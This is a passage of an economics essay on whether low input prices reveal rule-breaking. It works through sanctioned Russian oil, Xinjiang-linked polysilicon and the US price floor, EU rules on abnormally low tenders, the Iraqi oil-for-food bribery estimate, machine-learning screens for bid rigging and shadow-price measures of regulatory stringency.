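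Russian oil has partly behaved this way. Urals, the main Russian export blend, usually sold for about $2 a barrel less than Brent, the international benchmark, but the gap passed $30 after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, according to *How oil price discounts became a barometer of the sanction's effectiveness* (Aris, 2025). In October 2025 the United States sanctioned the producers Rosneft and Lukoil. From 21 November, the sanctions banned transactions with the two companies and exposed their trading partners to possible sanctions, S&P Global reported. India's five largest refineries refused cargoes due after that date. The discount at Russian ports rose from between $12 and $13 to $23.50, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's flagship oil price drops as buyers retreat ahead of US sanctions*.

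The figures for 2026 are harder to interpret. On 27 February, Urals delivered to India cost $11.99 less than Brent. Washington waived sanctions on cargoes already at sea, for India on 5 March and for everyone a week later. By 19 March the discount had become a premium of $6, according to S&P Global's *Urals DAP India crude soars to record premium over Dated Brent* (2026). Legal risk fell and the price rose, which is consistent with the formula. But in the same weeks, the war with Iran had almost halted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. Indian refineries had lost much of their usual Gulf crude, and Urals is a close substitute for it. We can't tell from the price alone how much of the $18 swing came from the waivers and how much from the war.

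The size of the discount also depends on where it is measured. On that same 19 March, Urals loading at the Baltic port of Primorsk was still $28.75 below Brent. In early November the port discounts were $31 in the Baltic and $33 on the Black Sea, yet oil for delivery to India's west coast in December was only $2.25 cheaper than Brent, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Oil Discounts Hit 3-Year High as Middle East Supplies Recover* (2026). Freight explains nearly all of the difference. The Insider's *Скидки на российскую нефть достигли максимума с 2023 года* puts the cost of shipping a barrel from Primorsk to India or China at $28.60 to $32.70.

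The port discount in November mostly reflected the cost of tankers, so it was a poor gauge of sanctions enforcement. But the law affects that cost too. Before 2022 much of this oil made a short trip to European refineries, and the EU's embargo is one reason it now travels to Asia. Reuters' *Urals Prices Fall to Lowest in Six Weeks at Russian Ports* reports that traders also blame scarce tankers and the danger of attack in the Black Sea and the Red Sea.

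The delivered price is the better guide to the discount refineries want for taking on legal risk, but it also reflects the quality of the oil. Urals contains 1.2 to 1.4% sulphur, against 0.4% or less for Brent (Voloshin 2026, *Holding its ground*), and it is heavier, so it costs more to refine. The $2.25 discount that remained in November is about the size of the ordinary pre-war discount. Either Indian refineries saw almost no legal risk in buying Russian oil by then, or they did see some and the after-effects of the Gulf shortage kept it from showing in the price.

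## Lawful and unlawful reasons for the same low price

The discount on a barrel of Russian oil can come from legal risk, sulphur content or the cost of a tanker. A low price for a manufactured input has even more possible explanations, most of them lawful. The table lists ten common ones, with evidence that would help distinguish each from the others.

| Reason for the low price | Evidence that would point to it |
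|---|---|
| Productivity | The plant uses less material, power or labour per unit than its rivals |
| Scale | Larger plants have lower unit costs than smaller ones under the same rules |
| Resources | The discount shrinks when the plant has to buy its ore elsewhere |
| Energy | Power-hungry goods have the largest discounts, which change with the electricity tariff |
| Subsidy | Public accounts show grants, or banks keep lending to firms that lose money |
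| Overcapacity | Stocks grow, production lines stand idle and firms sell below their own costs |
| Exchange rate | All the country's exports get cheaper in dollars at once, while prices at home stay put |
| Lawful low wages | Payrolls match the legal wage, and workers can quit and do |
| Breach of labour rules | Workers report unpaid hours or can't leave, and costs rise after inspections |
| Breach of environmental rules | Instruments detect the pollution, or the plant buys too few chemicals to treat its waste |

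Very little of the evidence that distinguishes lawful from unlawful reasons for a low price consists of prices. Prices are fairly good evidence of an exchange-rate effect, because a rich mine or a dishonest employer doesn't make all of a country's exports cheaper on the same day. But to tell low-paid work from forced work, somebody has to find out whether the worker could have refused the job.

The causes also overlap. A cheap state loan may pay for a larger plant with lower unit costs, and if enough firms get such loans, the industry ends up with too many plants. The saving from the larger plant is due to both subsidy and scale, so there may be no correct way to divide the discount between them.

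### Polysilicon and Xinjiang

Polysilicon producers smelt quartz into silicon metal and then purify the metal, which takes a great deal of electricity. Most polysilicon goes into solar panels, but it can also be refined further for computer chips. China's share of world output rose from under 1% to over 90% in twenty years, according to 凤凰网's *美国对进口多晶硅设每公斤21美元最低限价，瓦克CEO称帮不了本土产业* (2026).

Some of that output comes from Xinjiang, the north-western region where the Chinese government has interned large numbers of Uyghurs. *In broad daylight* (Murphy and Elimä, 2021) draws largely on government and company documents to trace the solar industry's links to the region's labour-transfer programmes, in which officials place rural people in jobs. IPAC, an international group of legislators, said in its *Statement on Evidence of Uyghur Forced Labour in Global Solar Supply Chains* (2021) that all four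 of the region's major polysilicon makers had taken part in the programmes or used suppliers linked to them. Xinjiang then made about 45% of the world's polysilicon.

China's government replies that the programmes are lawful and voluntary and that they relieve poverty. Murphy and Elimä answer that workers live under a constant threat of re-education and internment, so many can't refuse a job or leave it. Both sides accept that the transfers happen, but they disagree about whether a worker could say no. Payroll records can't settle that, because a coerced worker may get the same wage as a willing one, in which case the breach wouldn't lower the price.

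Since June 2022, the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act has banned US imports of anything made wholly or partly in Xinjiang, or by firms suspected of using Uyghur forced labour, unless the importer can show that no forced labour was involved. By August 2023, American customs officers had stopped more than 5,000 shipments for investigation, according to the Modern Slavery PEC, a British research centre. Buying from a plant outside Xinjiang doesn't remove the problem. A plant in Sichuan that runs on hydropower may be purifying metal from Xinjiang, which made 56.5% of China's silicon metal in 2025, according to *US Section 232 solar import hurdles* (Bernreuter, 2026).

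Chinese producers also have large advantages that break no labour law. Coal is abundant in Xinjiang, and plants there have relied on cheap coal power. Where no rule charges for the harm from smoke and carbon dioxide, the price of that power leaves it out. That is a gap in regulation, but buying the electricity is legal.

The plants are also very big. Daqo, one of the main Chinese producers, made 53,469 tonnes in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Daqo New Energy Aktie* (2026). The three plants of its German rival Wacker can make about 80,000 tonnes in a whole year. Scale could make solar panels produced entirely in the United States much cheaper without any change in American labour law. Bernreuter cites a German-American study which found that, with one 40,000-tonne polysilicon plant and large factories for the later stages, such panels could leave the factory at 30.4 cents per watt,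 less than half of the 65 cents he estimates they cost now.

Subsidy is harder to measure. The White House's *Adjusting Imports of Polysilicon and Its Derivatives into the United States* (2026) blames foreign governments' policies for a glut that left 400,000 tons of polysilicon in stock by the end of 2024. The American government is hardly neutral, and it gives its own producers a tax credit of $3 per kilogram, about half the Chinese price. According to the National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* (2026), the American government's November 2026 findings on 14 economies listed industrial planning, preferential lending and inadequate labour protections together as unreasonable practices.

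### Two prices for one material

Since January 2023, OPIS, which reports commodity prices, has published a separate benchmark for polysilicon made outside China, because the market was splitting in two. On 10 March 2026 it assessed non-Chinese polysilicon at $18.942 per kilogram and the better Chinese grade at 46.083 yuan, or $6.71 (pv magazine India, 2026).

The two benchmarks are similar enough to compare, with some care. Under OPIS's *Solar Weekly Pricing and Methodology* (2025), both are weekly spot prices for at least one container, loading within 30 days. Both grades are good enough for the single-crystal ingots used in modern panels. The outside price includes freight and insurance to an Asian port, while the Chinese price is domestic. The outside material must also come with papers that trace its supply chain.

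Tax makes a bigger difference. Bernreuter Research's *Polysilicon Price Trend* (2025) explains that quotes in yuan always include 13% value added tax (VAT). OPIS appears to have converted the yuan price to dollars without removing the tax. Removing it lowers the price from $6.71 to $5.94 and widens the gap from $12.23 to $13.00.

The same correction works for other dates on which OPIS published both prices. The September 2025 figures come from pv magazine India's *China polysilicon prices climb 50.7% from July low despite growing inventories* (2025), and the January figures come from pv magazine's *Compliance premiums lift global polysilicon prices* (2026). The April figures come from a later pv magazine report. All are in dollars per kilogram.

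| Date | China, as quoted | China, without VAT | Outside China | Gap without VAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 September 2025 | 7.20 | 6.37 | 18.04 | 11.67 |
| 13 January 2026 | 7.66 | 6.78 | 18.73 | 11.95 |
| 10 March 2026 | 6.71 | 5.94 | 18.94 | 13.00 |
| 14 April 2026 | 4.99 | 4.42 | 19.14 | 14.72 |

The latest price outside China is $19.312, from the end of September, according to pv magazine's *Global polysilicon prices hold steady as China price gains meet buyer resistance* (2026). The latest Chinese price is 40.1 yuan ($5.98 with tax, $5.29 without), from late November, according to *China polysilicon spot trading thins amid steep futures discounts* (2026). The gap before tax is still about $14.

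Contract terms are the weak point of the comparison. Much of the trade outside China runs on long-term contracts at fairly stable prices, and by April 2026 spot sales there had shrunk to a few hundred tonnes a month, compared with Chinese production of around 100,000 tonnes a month. The benchmark price outside China therefore rests on few deals, and other sources give quite different figures. *Five years of US polysilicon imports* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that American importers paid $190 million for 6,791 tonnes in 2025, or about $28 per kilogram. Older contracts or chip-grade material may have raised that average.

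### Why the gap doesn't measure labour abuse

If the gap measured labour abuse, abuse would have worsened by almost a quarter between January and April 2026. Traders gave a different explanation for the price movements. The Chinese price had risen 50.7%, from 33.975 to 51.2 yuan, between 1 July and 16 September 2025, while unsold stocks passed 500,000 tonnes. Industry insiders told OPIS that buyers and sellers expected the government to close surplus plants and restrict production.

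In January 2026 China's market regulator told producers to stop coordinating their output and prices because they risked breaking antitrust law. The price then fell from 53.333 yuan to 34.071 in three months. The glut probably mattered more than the warning, but if the warning contributed, stricter antitrust enforcement helped make the material cheaper. Later in the year the same regulator issued pricing guidelines, producers promised not to sell below cost, and the price recovered to 40 yuan or more.

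Some firms had certainly been selling cheaply. China's solar industry association reportedly put the average full cost of polysilicon in January at 54.125 yuan and complained that some companies were charging 43 to 45 yuan, 17% to 20% less, which could mean they were selling at a loss. But pv magazine India also reported that one major producer's full cost had been 43.46 yuan in the previous quarter, a fifth below the January average, so a price that looks like dumping may partly reflect an efficient plant.

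A glut can also keep illegal savings out of the price. Bernreuter Research describes the usual forecasting method, which ranks plants by cash cost, the cost of running them excluding depreciation. The price tends to settle near the cash cost of the most expensive plant whose output buyers still need. If that plant obeys every law, a cheaper plant that coerces its workers keeps the saving, as the uninspected foundries did.

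Wages at the polysilicon plants cannot account for much of the gap either. In April 2026 a price of 31 to 32 yuan covered only raw materials and electricity at the major producers, according to pv magazine. The producer with the full cost of 43.46 yuan had a cash cost of 33.95. Subtracting the price without VAT from that cash cost leaves about 6 yuan, less than a dollar, for all other running costs, including wages. This is a rough estimate, because the figures come from different quarters and possibly different firms, but even unpaid labour at the plant would explain little of a $13 gap. Coerced labour in quartz mines and silicon furnaces could also contribute to the gap, since any saving there would be hidden in the price of the raw materials.

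Much of the gap arises outside China. 凤凰网 reports that Wacker's production cost is an estimated $10 to $13 per kilogram, so polysilicon that sells for $19 is priced $6 to $9 above what Wacker would spend to make it. Conditions in Chinese factories cannot lower Wacker's costs or directly explain that margin. Daqo's full cost was $5.37 in the third quarter of 2026, roughly $5 to $8 less than Wacker's. Scale, power, subsidy, efficiency, wages and any abuse must together explain this remaining difference, part of which exists because Wacker's plants are running far below capacity.

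Buyers pay the margin largely because of American trade rules. In January 2026 some were paying extra for supplies that they expected to satisfy both the rules that would follow from a national-security investigation of polysilicon imports and those that penalize ties to "foreign entities of concern", including many Chinese firms. By April some were paying considerably more for American polysilicon than for other material from outside China. Nobody suggests that German or Malaysian plants use Uyghur labour, so the premium for American polysilicon over theirs can't be a price for avoiding it.

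The outside price also doesn't track the forced-labour import ban very well. OPIS assessed it at $28.2 in August 2023, according to pv magazine (2023), and at $18.043 in September 2025, a fall of more than a third while the ban was in force. Some Chinese polysilicon with adequate documentation can still reach the American market in finished panels, and pv magazine (2025) reported that this cheap material was holding down the price of its foreign competitors.

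### A price floor of $21

On 4 December 2026 the United States added a minimum import price of $21 per kilogram on polysilicon. The White House proclamation requires importers to document the terms of their first independent American sale, normally by certifying a price of at least $21. If the declared import value is below $21, they pay the difference as a tariff, which is $3 for polysilicon declared at $18 and $15 for polysilicon declared at $6. An importer without the documents pays a tariff of the full $21, whatever the seller charged.

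The floor applies to imports from every country. Its stated purpose is to protect national security by keeping American producers in business, since chipmaking uses only 2.4% of the world's polysilicon and a plant needs solar customers to survive. The proclamation doesn't mention forced labour.

The floor removes information from American prices, much as high detection did in the foundry example. Polysilicon that would otherwise cost $6, $12 or $19 now costs an American buyer at least $21, before any exemption. The invoice price may change too, because, as Bernreuter points out, the foreign supplier keeps the extra profit under a minimum price. A seller that used to charge $6 can charge $21, and customs records will then show a high price even though the seller's factory operates exactly as before.

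### What the price series could teach a system

Suppose a cost-trained system receives only the two OPIS series, with dates and technical specifications. Two materials that do the same job have sold at very different prices for over a year, and freight is unlikely to explain so large a difference. If every buyer could switch freely, more would have bought the cheaper material and the prices would have moved closer together. The system could reasonably infer that some attribute of origin missing from its data matters to buyers, and predict that the gap would persist.

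The system couldn't determine whether that attribute was a labour law, a tariff, a boycott or a defect that the specification leaves out. It also couldn't learn from the Chinese series why Chinese polysilicon is cheap. Most of the large movements in that series followed news about capacity and pricing policy. If other causes stayed roughly constant, as coal power and coercion may have done, the system couldn't estimate their effects from the series. A longer series of the same kind wouldn't fix this, just as it wouldn't help distinguish lawful wages from withheld ones.

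A system that treated the gap as a measure of coercion would also make bad predictions. If the United States repealed its import restrictions, the gap would probably narrow, and the system's estimate of coercion in Xinjiang would fall even if conditions there had not changed. If the labour transfers ended but the restrictions stayed, the gap might not change for years, leaving the estimate too high.

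Whether the system's data shows two prices depends on which price series it includes. Bernreuter Research gives Chinese polysilicon 95% of the weight in its global average. On 3 December 2025 that average was $6.88, while polysilicon from outside China cost $18. A system trained only on the average would have had no sign that some buyers were paying more than twice as much.

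## Treating a low price as evidence of rule-breaking

A buyer who can't tell from a price why an input is cheap can ask the supplier. EU procurement law requires public buyers to ask for an explanation when they receive an abnormally low tender, and what happens to the bid then depends on the answer.

### The duty to ask

Article 69 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2014/24/EU* (2014) requires public buyers to ask bidders to explain their price or costs whenever a tender appears abnormally low for the works, supplies or services. The article gives no percentage below which a tender counts as abnormally low, and public buyers have often found it hard to interpret. In 2025 the European Parliament asked the Commission for a clear, harmonised way of assessing abnormally low prices, mainly out of concern about subsidised firms from outside the EU.

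Bidders can justify a low price by pointing to the economics of their manufacturing process, a technical solution, unusually favourable conditions or the originality of what they offer. They can also address State aid, their compliance with environmental, social and labour law, and the rules on subcontractors. If the three foundries in the earlier example were bidding for a public contract, foundry B could cite its hydropower contract. Foundry C, which skips fume treatment and overtime pay, would have more trouble justifying its price.

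The buyer then assesses the evidence in consultation with the bidder. It may reject the tender only if the evidence doesn't satisfactorily explain the low price.

A buyer must reject a tender once it has established that the tender is abnormally low *because* it breaches environmental, social or labour obligations. These obligations come from EU and national law, collective agreements and a list of international conventions, which includes the Montreal Protocol and the International Labour Organization's convention on forced labour. It is hard to show that a breach lowered the price if, for example, a foundry underpays its night shift but also has cheap electricity.

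If a tender is low because the bidder received state aid, the buyer can reject it on that ground alone only if the bidder fails to prove, within a reasonable deadline, that the aid was compatible with the EU's internal market. A buyer that rejects a tender on this ground must inform the Commission.

Article 69 requires an explanation only when a bid looks abnormally low, so it can miss rule-breakers who charge a normal price. Sanchez-Graells, a procurement lawyer, points out that under these rules nobody screens even a winning bid for illegal State aid unless it looks abnormally low. The same is true of labour and pollution violations. Uninspected foundries that leave their filters off but charge the full lawful price of 112 would never have to explain themselves under the article.

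A buyer that learns of the breach in some other way can still act. Giosa (2026) notes that the directive allows buyers to exclude firms for failing to comply with environmental law, but it does not require them to. So a foundry that leaves its filters idle can face compulsory rejection if it passes the saving on to the buyer, but may face no consequence if it keeps the money.

### How much a low quote proves

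Suppose 10% of the suppliers in a market break the rules. Suppose also that 40% of these violators quote at least 30% below the median price, and that 8% of the other suppliers do, for lawful reasons. By Bayes' rule, which combines how common something is with how well the evidence fits it, the probability that a supplier quoting that low is a violator is

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.40}{0.10 \times 0.40 + 0.90 \times 0.08} = \frac{0.040}{0.112} \approx 36\%.$$

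Suppose there are 1,000 suppliers, 100 of which break the rules. Of those violators, 40 quote low prices, as do 72 of the 900 other suppliers. The buyer sees 112 low quotes, 72 of them from firms that have done nothing wrong. The remaining 60 violators quote ordinary prices and escape notice.

The low quote is still evidence of a violation. It raises the probability from 10% to 36%, because violators are five times as likely as other suppliers to quote that low. But the result depends heavily on how common violations are. If only 1% of suppliers broke the rules, a low quote would raise the probability to about 5%. If 30% did, it would raise it to 68%. The probability exceeds 50% only if more than a sixth of suppliers are violators.

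This is a good reason to ask suppliers to explain a low price before rejecting them. Suppose 70% of the low-quoting violators can't explain their price satisfactorily, and neither can 10% of the low-quoting honest firms, perhaps because they keep poor records. That leaves 28 violators and about 7 honest firms, so a supplier that quotes low and fails to explain it has about an 80% chance of being a violator. Most of the gain in accuracy comes from the supplier's response rather than its price.

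Even a flagged violator may be cheap for a lawful reason. If violators have lawful reasons to be cheap as often as other suppliers do, 8 of the 100 violators would have quoted that low even if they had obeyed every rule. The breach then explains the low price of only about 32 of the 112 flagged suppliers, or 29%, and Article 69 requires rejection only in such cases.

The calculation also assumes the 40% and the 8%. Estimating them requires investigating suppliers and recording which ones broke the rules. A list of quotes shows only that 11.2% of suppliers quote low. That total would also fit a market where 20% of suppliers are violators and 24% of those quote low, in which case 43% of low quotes would come from violators. It would also fit a market where violators quote low as often as everyone else, in which case a low quote would not be evidence of rule-breaking.

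### The proposed Public Procurement Act

On 9 September 2026 the European Commission proposed a Public Procurement Act to replace the 2014 directive and two related ones. A draft that leaked before adoption, introduced by the Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum*, rewrites the article on abnormally low tenders. Other provisions changed after the leak, so this one may have too.

| Step | Directive in force | Leaked draft |
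|---|---|---|
| When the buyer must ask | The tender appears abnormally low | The price is significantly below the other tenders, the buyer's own estimate or past prices for comparable contracts |
| What the bidder must show | What accounts for the low price | That the price is viable for the whole life of the contract |
| If the explanation fails | The buyer may reject the tender | The buyer must exclude the bidder |
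| Breach of labour, social or environmental law | The buyer must reject the tender if it establishes that the breach made the price low | The buyer must exclude the bidder if the evidence doesn't satisfactorily account for compliance |

The draft specifies what buyers should compare a price with, but still doesn't define "significantly". Its larger change is that buyers would have to exclude any bidder who can't satisfactorily explain a low price, whereas today they may keep such a bidder in the competition. In the example above, 35 suppliers had no satisfactory explanation, so a buyer would have to exclude all of them, including the 7 honest ones.

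The last row matters most where enforcement is weak. If no inspector has visited foundry C for years, a public buyer in another country will struggle to prove that its filters are off. Under the draft, the foundry would have to supply evidence that it complied. Neither version helps with a regulatory gap, because a foundry that vents its fumes legally can truthfully report that it obeys every rule.

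The draft also requires buyers to presume that a firm's tender is abnormally low if the Commission has barred the firm from a contract in the same field within the past three years under the EU's rules on foreign subsidies. This presumption is based on the firm's record and holds unless the firm proves otherwise. Cyprus Mail's *EU proposes simpler public tender rules, ‘Buy European’ criteria* (2026) reports that the wider reform is meant partly to counter cheap goods from Chinese companies that may be subsidised.

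The adopted proposal would also give price less weight. According to the European Commission's *Questions and answers on the EU Public Procurement Act*, quality should normally carry at least 30% of the weight, and 50% for labour-intensive contracts. Buyers could still decide on price alone if the specifications or contract conditions were enough to ensure quality.

Suppose a buyer gives up to 70 points for price, in proportion to the lowest bid, and up to 30 for quality. Foundry C, at 104, gets all 70 price points, and foundry A, at 112, gets 65. A can win only by beating C by more than 5 points on quality. Their castings are identical, so the buyer would have to score something besides the casting. The Commission says working conditions count as part of what the buyer is purchasing if they affect the people carrying out the contract. A buyer could therefore award points for proper overtime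 pay if it had a way to check.

The reform would treat convicted firms more harshly. At present, a firm convicted of a serious crime can remain eligible for contracts by showing that it has reformed. Mondaq's *Proposed EU Public Procurement Act* explains that this would no longer be possible after a final conviction for one of the listed offences. The leaked version added environmental crimes and the illegal employment of workers from outside the EU to the list, according to Clifford Chance's *EU Public Procurement Reform* (2026). The European Transport Workers' Federation objects that buyers still wouldn't have to exclude firms that have violated employment law. There will also be few convictions of any kind where nobody inspects.

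Article 69 will stay in force for some time. National Law Review's *EU Public Procurement Act* reports that the EU institutions aim to finish negotiating by the end of 2027, and the Act would apply two years after entering into force. According to Clifford Chance, 17 member states would have preferred another directive, which would leave them more freedom in applying the rules.

### When the buyer causes the low price

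Private companies mostly have no equivalent of Article 69, but a very low price is also a common warning sign in human-rights due diligence, the checks a company makes for abuses linked to its business. *Offering lowest cost goods or services*, guidance from the human-rights non-profit Shift, suggests that buyers ask how they know a lowest bid reflects greater efficiency and not costs pushed onto workers.

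Shift is concerned both with spotting bad suppliers and with how a buyer's demand for low prices can help cause labour violations. A company that promises its customers the lowest prices may press its suppliers until they can't afford to obey labour law. The suppliers may then demand excessive overtime, withhold wages or neglect safety. Shift thinks the risk is greatest in countries where the minimum wage leaves workers poor and the law protects them badly, on paper or in practice.

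Buyers' price demands complicate the calculation above. If a buyer tells every supplier to quote 30% below the median or lose the order, the honest firms that stay will quote low too, so a low quote will no longer distinguish them from violators. Some firms that used to obey the rules may also start breaking them, which would increase the number of violators just as price becomes less useful for finding them.

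Subcontracting weakens the signal further. Shift describes a December 2024 report by China Labor Watch, a campaign group, on coffee farms that supplied Nestlé and Starbucks. Under pressure for cheaper coffee, suppliers bought from smaller, uncertified "ghost farms", where investigators recorded child labour and excessive hours. A certified supplier that did this could accurately report its own wages and costs without mentioning the farm that made the low price possible.

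One remedy is to ask for a breakdown of the price. ACT, a coalition of more than 40 clothing brands that works with the IndustriALL union, commits its members to itemizing labour costs in the prices they pay. If a factory quotes the labour in a shirt separately, the buyer can compare that figure with the legal wage for the hours of sewing. The buyer can then check whether the quote leaves enough money for lawful pay, but not whether the workers receive it.

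### Underpriced Iraqi oil

Forensic economists look for hidden misconduct in data such as prices. Hsieh and Moretti (2006), in *Did Iraq Cheat the United Nations?*, used a low price as evidence of bribery. From 1997 to early 2003, the UN's Oil-for-Food Program allowed Iraq to sell oil and spend the proceeds on humanitarian supplies. Hsieh and Moretti suspected that Iraq deliberately set its official price too low so that buyers could resell the oil at the market price and secretly return part of the profit to the Iraqi government, outside the UN's control.

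They compared the price gap between Iraqi oil and close substitutes during the programme with the gap before it. Subtracting the earlier gap removes any lasting difference in quality, which could otherwise be mistaken for bribery, and leaves the change that came with the programme. They estimated that Iraq collected $1.3 billion in bribes, about 2% of its oil revenues.

Other things could have changed at the same time, such as the political risk of dealing with Iraq. Two patterns in the data fit bribery better. The underpricing was larger when oil markets were volatile, when the UN would have found a false price hardest to spot. It also declined after the UN limited Iraq's control over its prices, and it isn't obvious why a discount for political risk or poor quality would have done so.

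The price gap measures what buyers gained, though, and they may have kept some of that gain. Any estimate of bribes has to assume what share of it they paid out.

This design is strong mostly because it uses knowledge that isn't in a price series. Hsieh and Moretti knew when the programme began, who set the price and when the UN changed the procedure. Someone with only the oil prices might have noticed that Iraqi oil had become cheap for its type, but buyers' fear of sanctions can also cause a discount, as with Russian oil, and prices alone don't show which cause is responsible.

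### Cartels and the pattern of bids

The best-developed systems for finding rule-breaking in prices look for bid rigging, in which firms that should be competing for a contract agree who will win it. This raises the price. Road builders in the Swiss canton of Ticino rigged every tender from January 1999 to March 2005, and prices rose by more than 30%, so a search for suspiciously low prices would not have detected the cartel.

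The Ticino cartel is also a case where stricter enforcement lowered prices, the opposite of its effect with the foundries' fume filters. Switzerland introduced fines for cartels in April 2004 and gave firms a year to adapt. The Ticino firms kept their cartel going until just before the fines could apply, and road building became cheaper once it ended.

The sign of a cartel is how its bids relate to one another. The chosen winner needs to bid safely below the others, whose losing bids are just for show and often close together. Statisticians measure such patterns with "screens", numbers calculated from all the bids in a tender. A common screen is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the bids divided by their average, which tends to fall when a cartel is active. The bids below are invented.

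| Tender | Bids | Coefficient of variation | Lowest coefficient for any three bids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | 100, 106, 112, 118, 124 | 8.5% | 5.1% |
| Rigged | 134, 140, 141, 142, 143 | 2.5% | 0.7% |
| Rigged, with an honest outsider | 100, 134, 140, 141, 142, 143 | 12.5% | 0.7% |

In the rigged tender, the winning bid is 6 below the next one, and the losing bids are 1 apart. In the competitive tender, all neighbouring bids are 6 apart.

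Huber and Imhof (2019) gave a range of such screens to machine-learning programs, using tenders from Swiss construction cartels whose periods of collusion and competition were known. The programs included lasso, a regression that discards weak predictors, and an average of several other methods. The programs classified more than 80% of tenders correctly.

Those cartels included all the bidders. In the last row of the table, one bidder isn't a member, and the coefficient of variation jumps to 12.5%, higher than in the competitive tender, so the bids no longer look rigged. Wallimann, Imhof and Huber (2020), in *A Machine Learning Approach for Flagging Incomplete Bid-rigging Cartels*, dealt with this by calculating the screens for every possible group of three or four bids. With six bids there are 35 such groups, and some contain only cartel members. The program receives the average, median,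 highest and lowest value of each screen across the groups. In the invented example, the lowest value for any group of three bids is 0.7% with or without the outsider.

They tested the idea by adding between one and five simulated competitive bids to each rigged Ticino tender. An older method, which compares two screens with fixed benchmarks, did no better than chance once there were three added bids, and recognized only 15% of the rigged tenders. Huber and Imhof's screens, used with a random forest (a program that averages many decision trees), were right 72% to 84% of the time, and their accuracy fell as competitive bids were added. The new method was right 77% to 86% of the time, and its accuracy didn't fall. With five added bids, it made 43% fewer errors than Huber and Imhof's screens.

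Cartels were harder to detect when the outside bidders were real. The new method correctly classified 67% to 84% of tenders with competitive bidders in data from two other Swiss cartels, See-Gaster and Graubünden, compared with 61% to 77% for Huber and Imhof's screens. Accuracy fell by 16 or 17 percentage points as the share of competitive bids grew. Wallimann and colleagues suggest that cartel members sometimes bid more aggressively when they expected competition, which the simulation couldn't capture.

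Wallimann and Sticher (2023), in *On suspicious tracks*, later applied the method to a market where nobody knows whether there is a cartel. They trained several programs on the Ticino, See-Gaster and Graubünden cases and ran them on 1,818 tenders from the Swiss Federal Railways. The programs had been right about 80% of the time on the old cases. They flagged between 2.6% and 10.9% of the railway tenders, depending on the method used and the confidence threshold.

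A program that is 80% accurate can still be wrong about most of the tenders it flags. Suppose 5% of tenders are rigged, and the program correctly classifies 80% of the rigged tenders and 80% of the honest ones. It would then flag 4% of all tenders correctly and 19% wrongly, so only about one flagged tender in six would be rigged. The railway programs must have wrongly flagged a smaller share than that 19%, since they flagged at most 10.9% of tenders. Only an investigation could establish how many of the flagged tenders were rigged.

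These programs need little data. Wallimann and Sticher use only the bids, partly because asking firms about matters such as spare capacity could alert a cartel. A cost-trained system could have the same figures, but it would lack the labels. Every tender in the programs' training data was marked as collusive or competitive, because the Swiss Competition Commission had investigated the firms and established when they colluded. The programs could therefore learn which patterns of bids go with collusion without first having to discover that cartels exist.

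Labels aren't always necessary for a first detection. Imhof, Karagök and Rutz (2018) found signs of the See-Gaster cartel with statistical tests, without knowing whether there were any cartels in the data. The Competition Commission opened an investigation in 2013, largely on that basis, and fined the firms in 2016. But the researchers already knew how cartels behave and chose the tests accordingly. (Whether a model could learn a hidden condition with neither labels nor such knowledge is a separate matter.)

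What the programs learn may not apply elsewhere either. Wallimann and Sticher cite work by Huber, Imhof and Ishii, who found that a cartel's effect on the distribution of bids depends on a country's institutions, so using a program outside the country where it was trained requires great caution.

Cartels can also make an honest tender look abnormally low. In the last row of the table, the honest outsider's bid of 100 is 29% below the median only because everyone else's price is too high. Comparing it with past contracts might not help, since in Ticino the past prices would soon have been cartel prices too. Under the leaked draft, the public buyer would have to question the one firm that wasn't cheating, and exclude it if its explanation wasn't good enough.

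## Measuring the strictness of regulation from cost data

Bid-rigging screens look for individual offenders, but economists also use cost data to estimate how strictly a whole industry or country is regulated, because direct measures are poor. In *Measuring Environmental Regulatory Stringency*, Brunel and Levinson (2013) list four obstacles that they consider conceptual, so more data alone wouldn't remove them. Regulation has many dimensions, so a country can be strict about smoke but lax about waste water. Cause and effect run both ways, as when a government tightens its rules because pollution got worse. The mix of industries also matters, since a country with many steelworks may spend more on pollution control than one with many banks, even if its rules are looser. Finally, rules are often looser for old plants than for new ones, so the burden depends on the age of the equipment.

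Firms, however, have to respond to whatever rules they actually face, and their responses affect what they buy and what they pay.

### Acting as if energy cost more

In *Shadow prices, environmental stringency and international competitiveness*, Van Soest, List and Jeppesen (2006) wanted a measure of regulatory strictness that would work outside the United States, because other countries lacked data on what firms spent to control pollution. They compared the market price of a polluting input with its shadow price in two industries across nine European countries. The shadow price here is what a firm would save on its other inputs by using one more unit of the polluting input while making the same amount of output.

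A firm that minimizes its costs keeps buying fuel as long as another tonne saves more than it costs. Suppose a tonne costs $400 and would save a foundry $500 in wages, yet the foundry doesn't buy it. Burning each tonne must then carry another cost of about $100, which economists call a wedge. It might come from running a required filter, or from the fine the foundry risks by leaving the filter off.

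The economist infers the $500 from the inputs the foundry uses and an assumption about technology, because nobody observes that cost directly. Suppose the cheapest way to make castings always involves spending equal amounts on labour and fuel, counting fuel at its full cost to the foundry. For each tonne of castings, the foundry uses 10 hours of labour at $20 an hour and 0.4 tonnes of fuel. The labour costs $200, so the fuel must also cost $200, or $500 a tonne of fuel. The foundry's bills show a price of $400 a tonne, which leaves a wedge of $100.

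The result depends heavily on the assumption about the furnace. If the cheapest mix for the foundry's type of furnace is 80 cents of fuel for every dollar of labour, then fuel costs the foundry $160, or exactly $400 a tonne. The wedge disappears, and the same prices and quantities no longer suggest regulation.

Hille (2017), in *Pollution havens*, applied a more flexible version to 33 sectors in 28 countries from 1995 to 2009. His cost formula allows for the plant and machinery an industry already has, and he estimates the formula and the wedges together. For each industry and country,

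$$Z = \alpha p + \lambda,$$

where $Z$ is the shadow price of energy, $p$ is its market price, $\alpha$ is an estimated coefficient and $\lambda$ is the wedge. A positive wedge means that the industry uses energy more sparingly than the international average would suggest, as it would under a strict climate policy. A negative one suggests that the government favours or subsidizes its energy use, at least by comparison with other governments. The table shows some of his estimates, in 2005 dollars per tonne of oil equivalent, a standard unit of energy.

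| Country | Chemicals, 1995–97 | Chemicals, 2007–09 | Metals, 1995–97 | Metals, 2007–09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 107 | 178 | −30 | 171 |
| Korea | 169 | −147 | −77 | −286 |
| Mexico | −200 | −42 | −130 | 12 |

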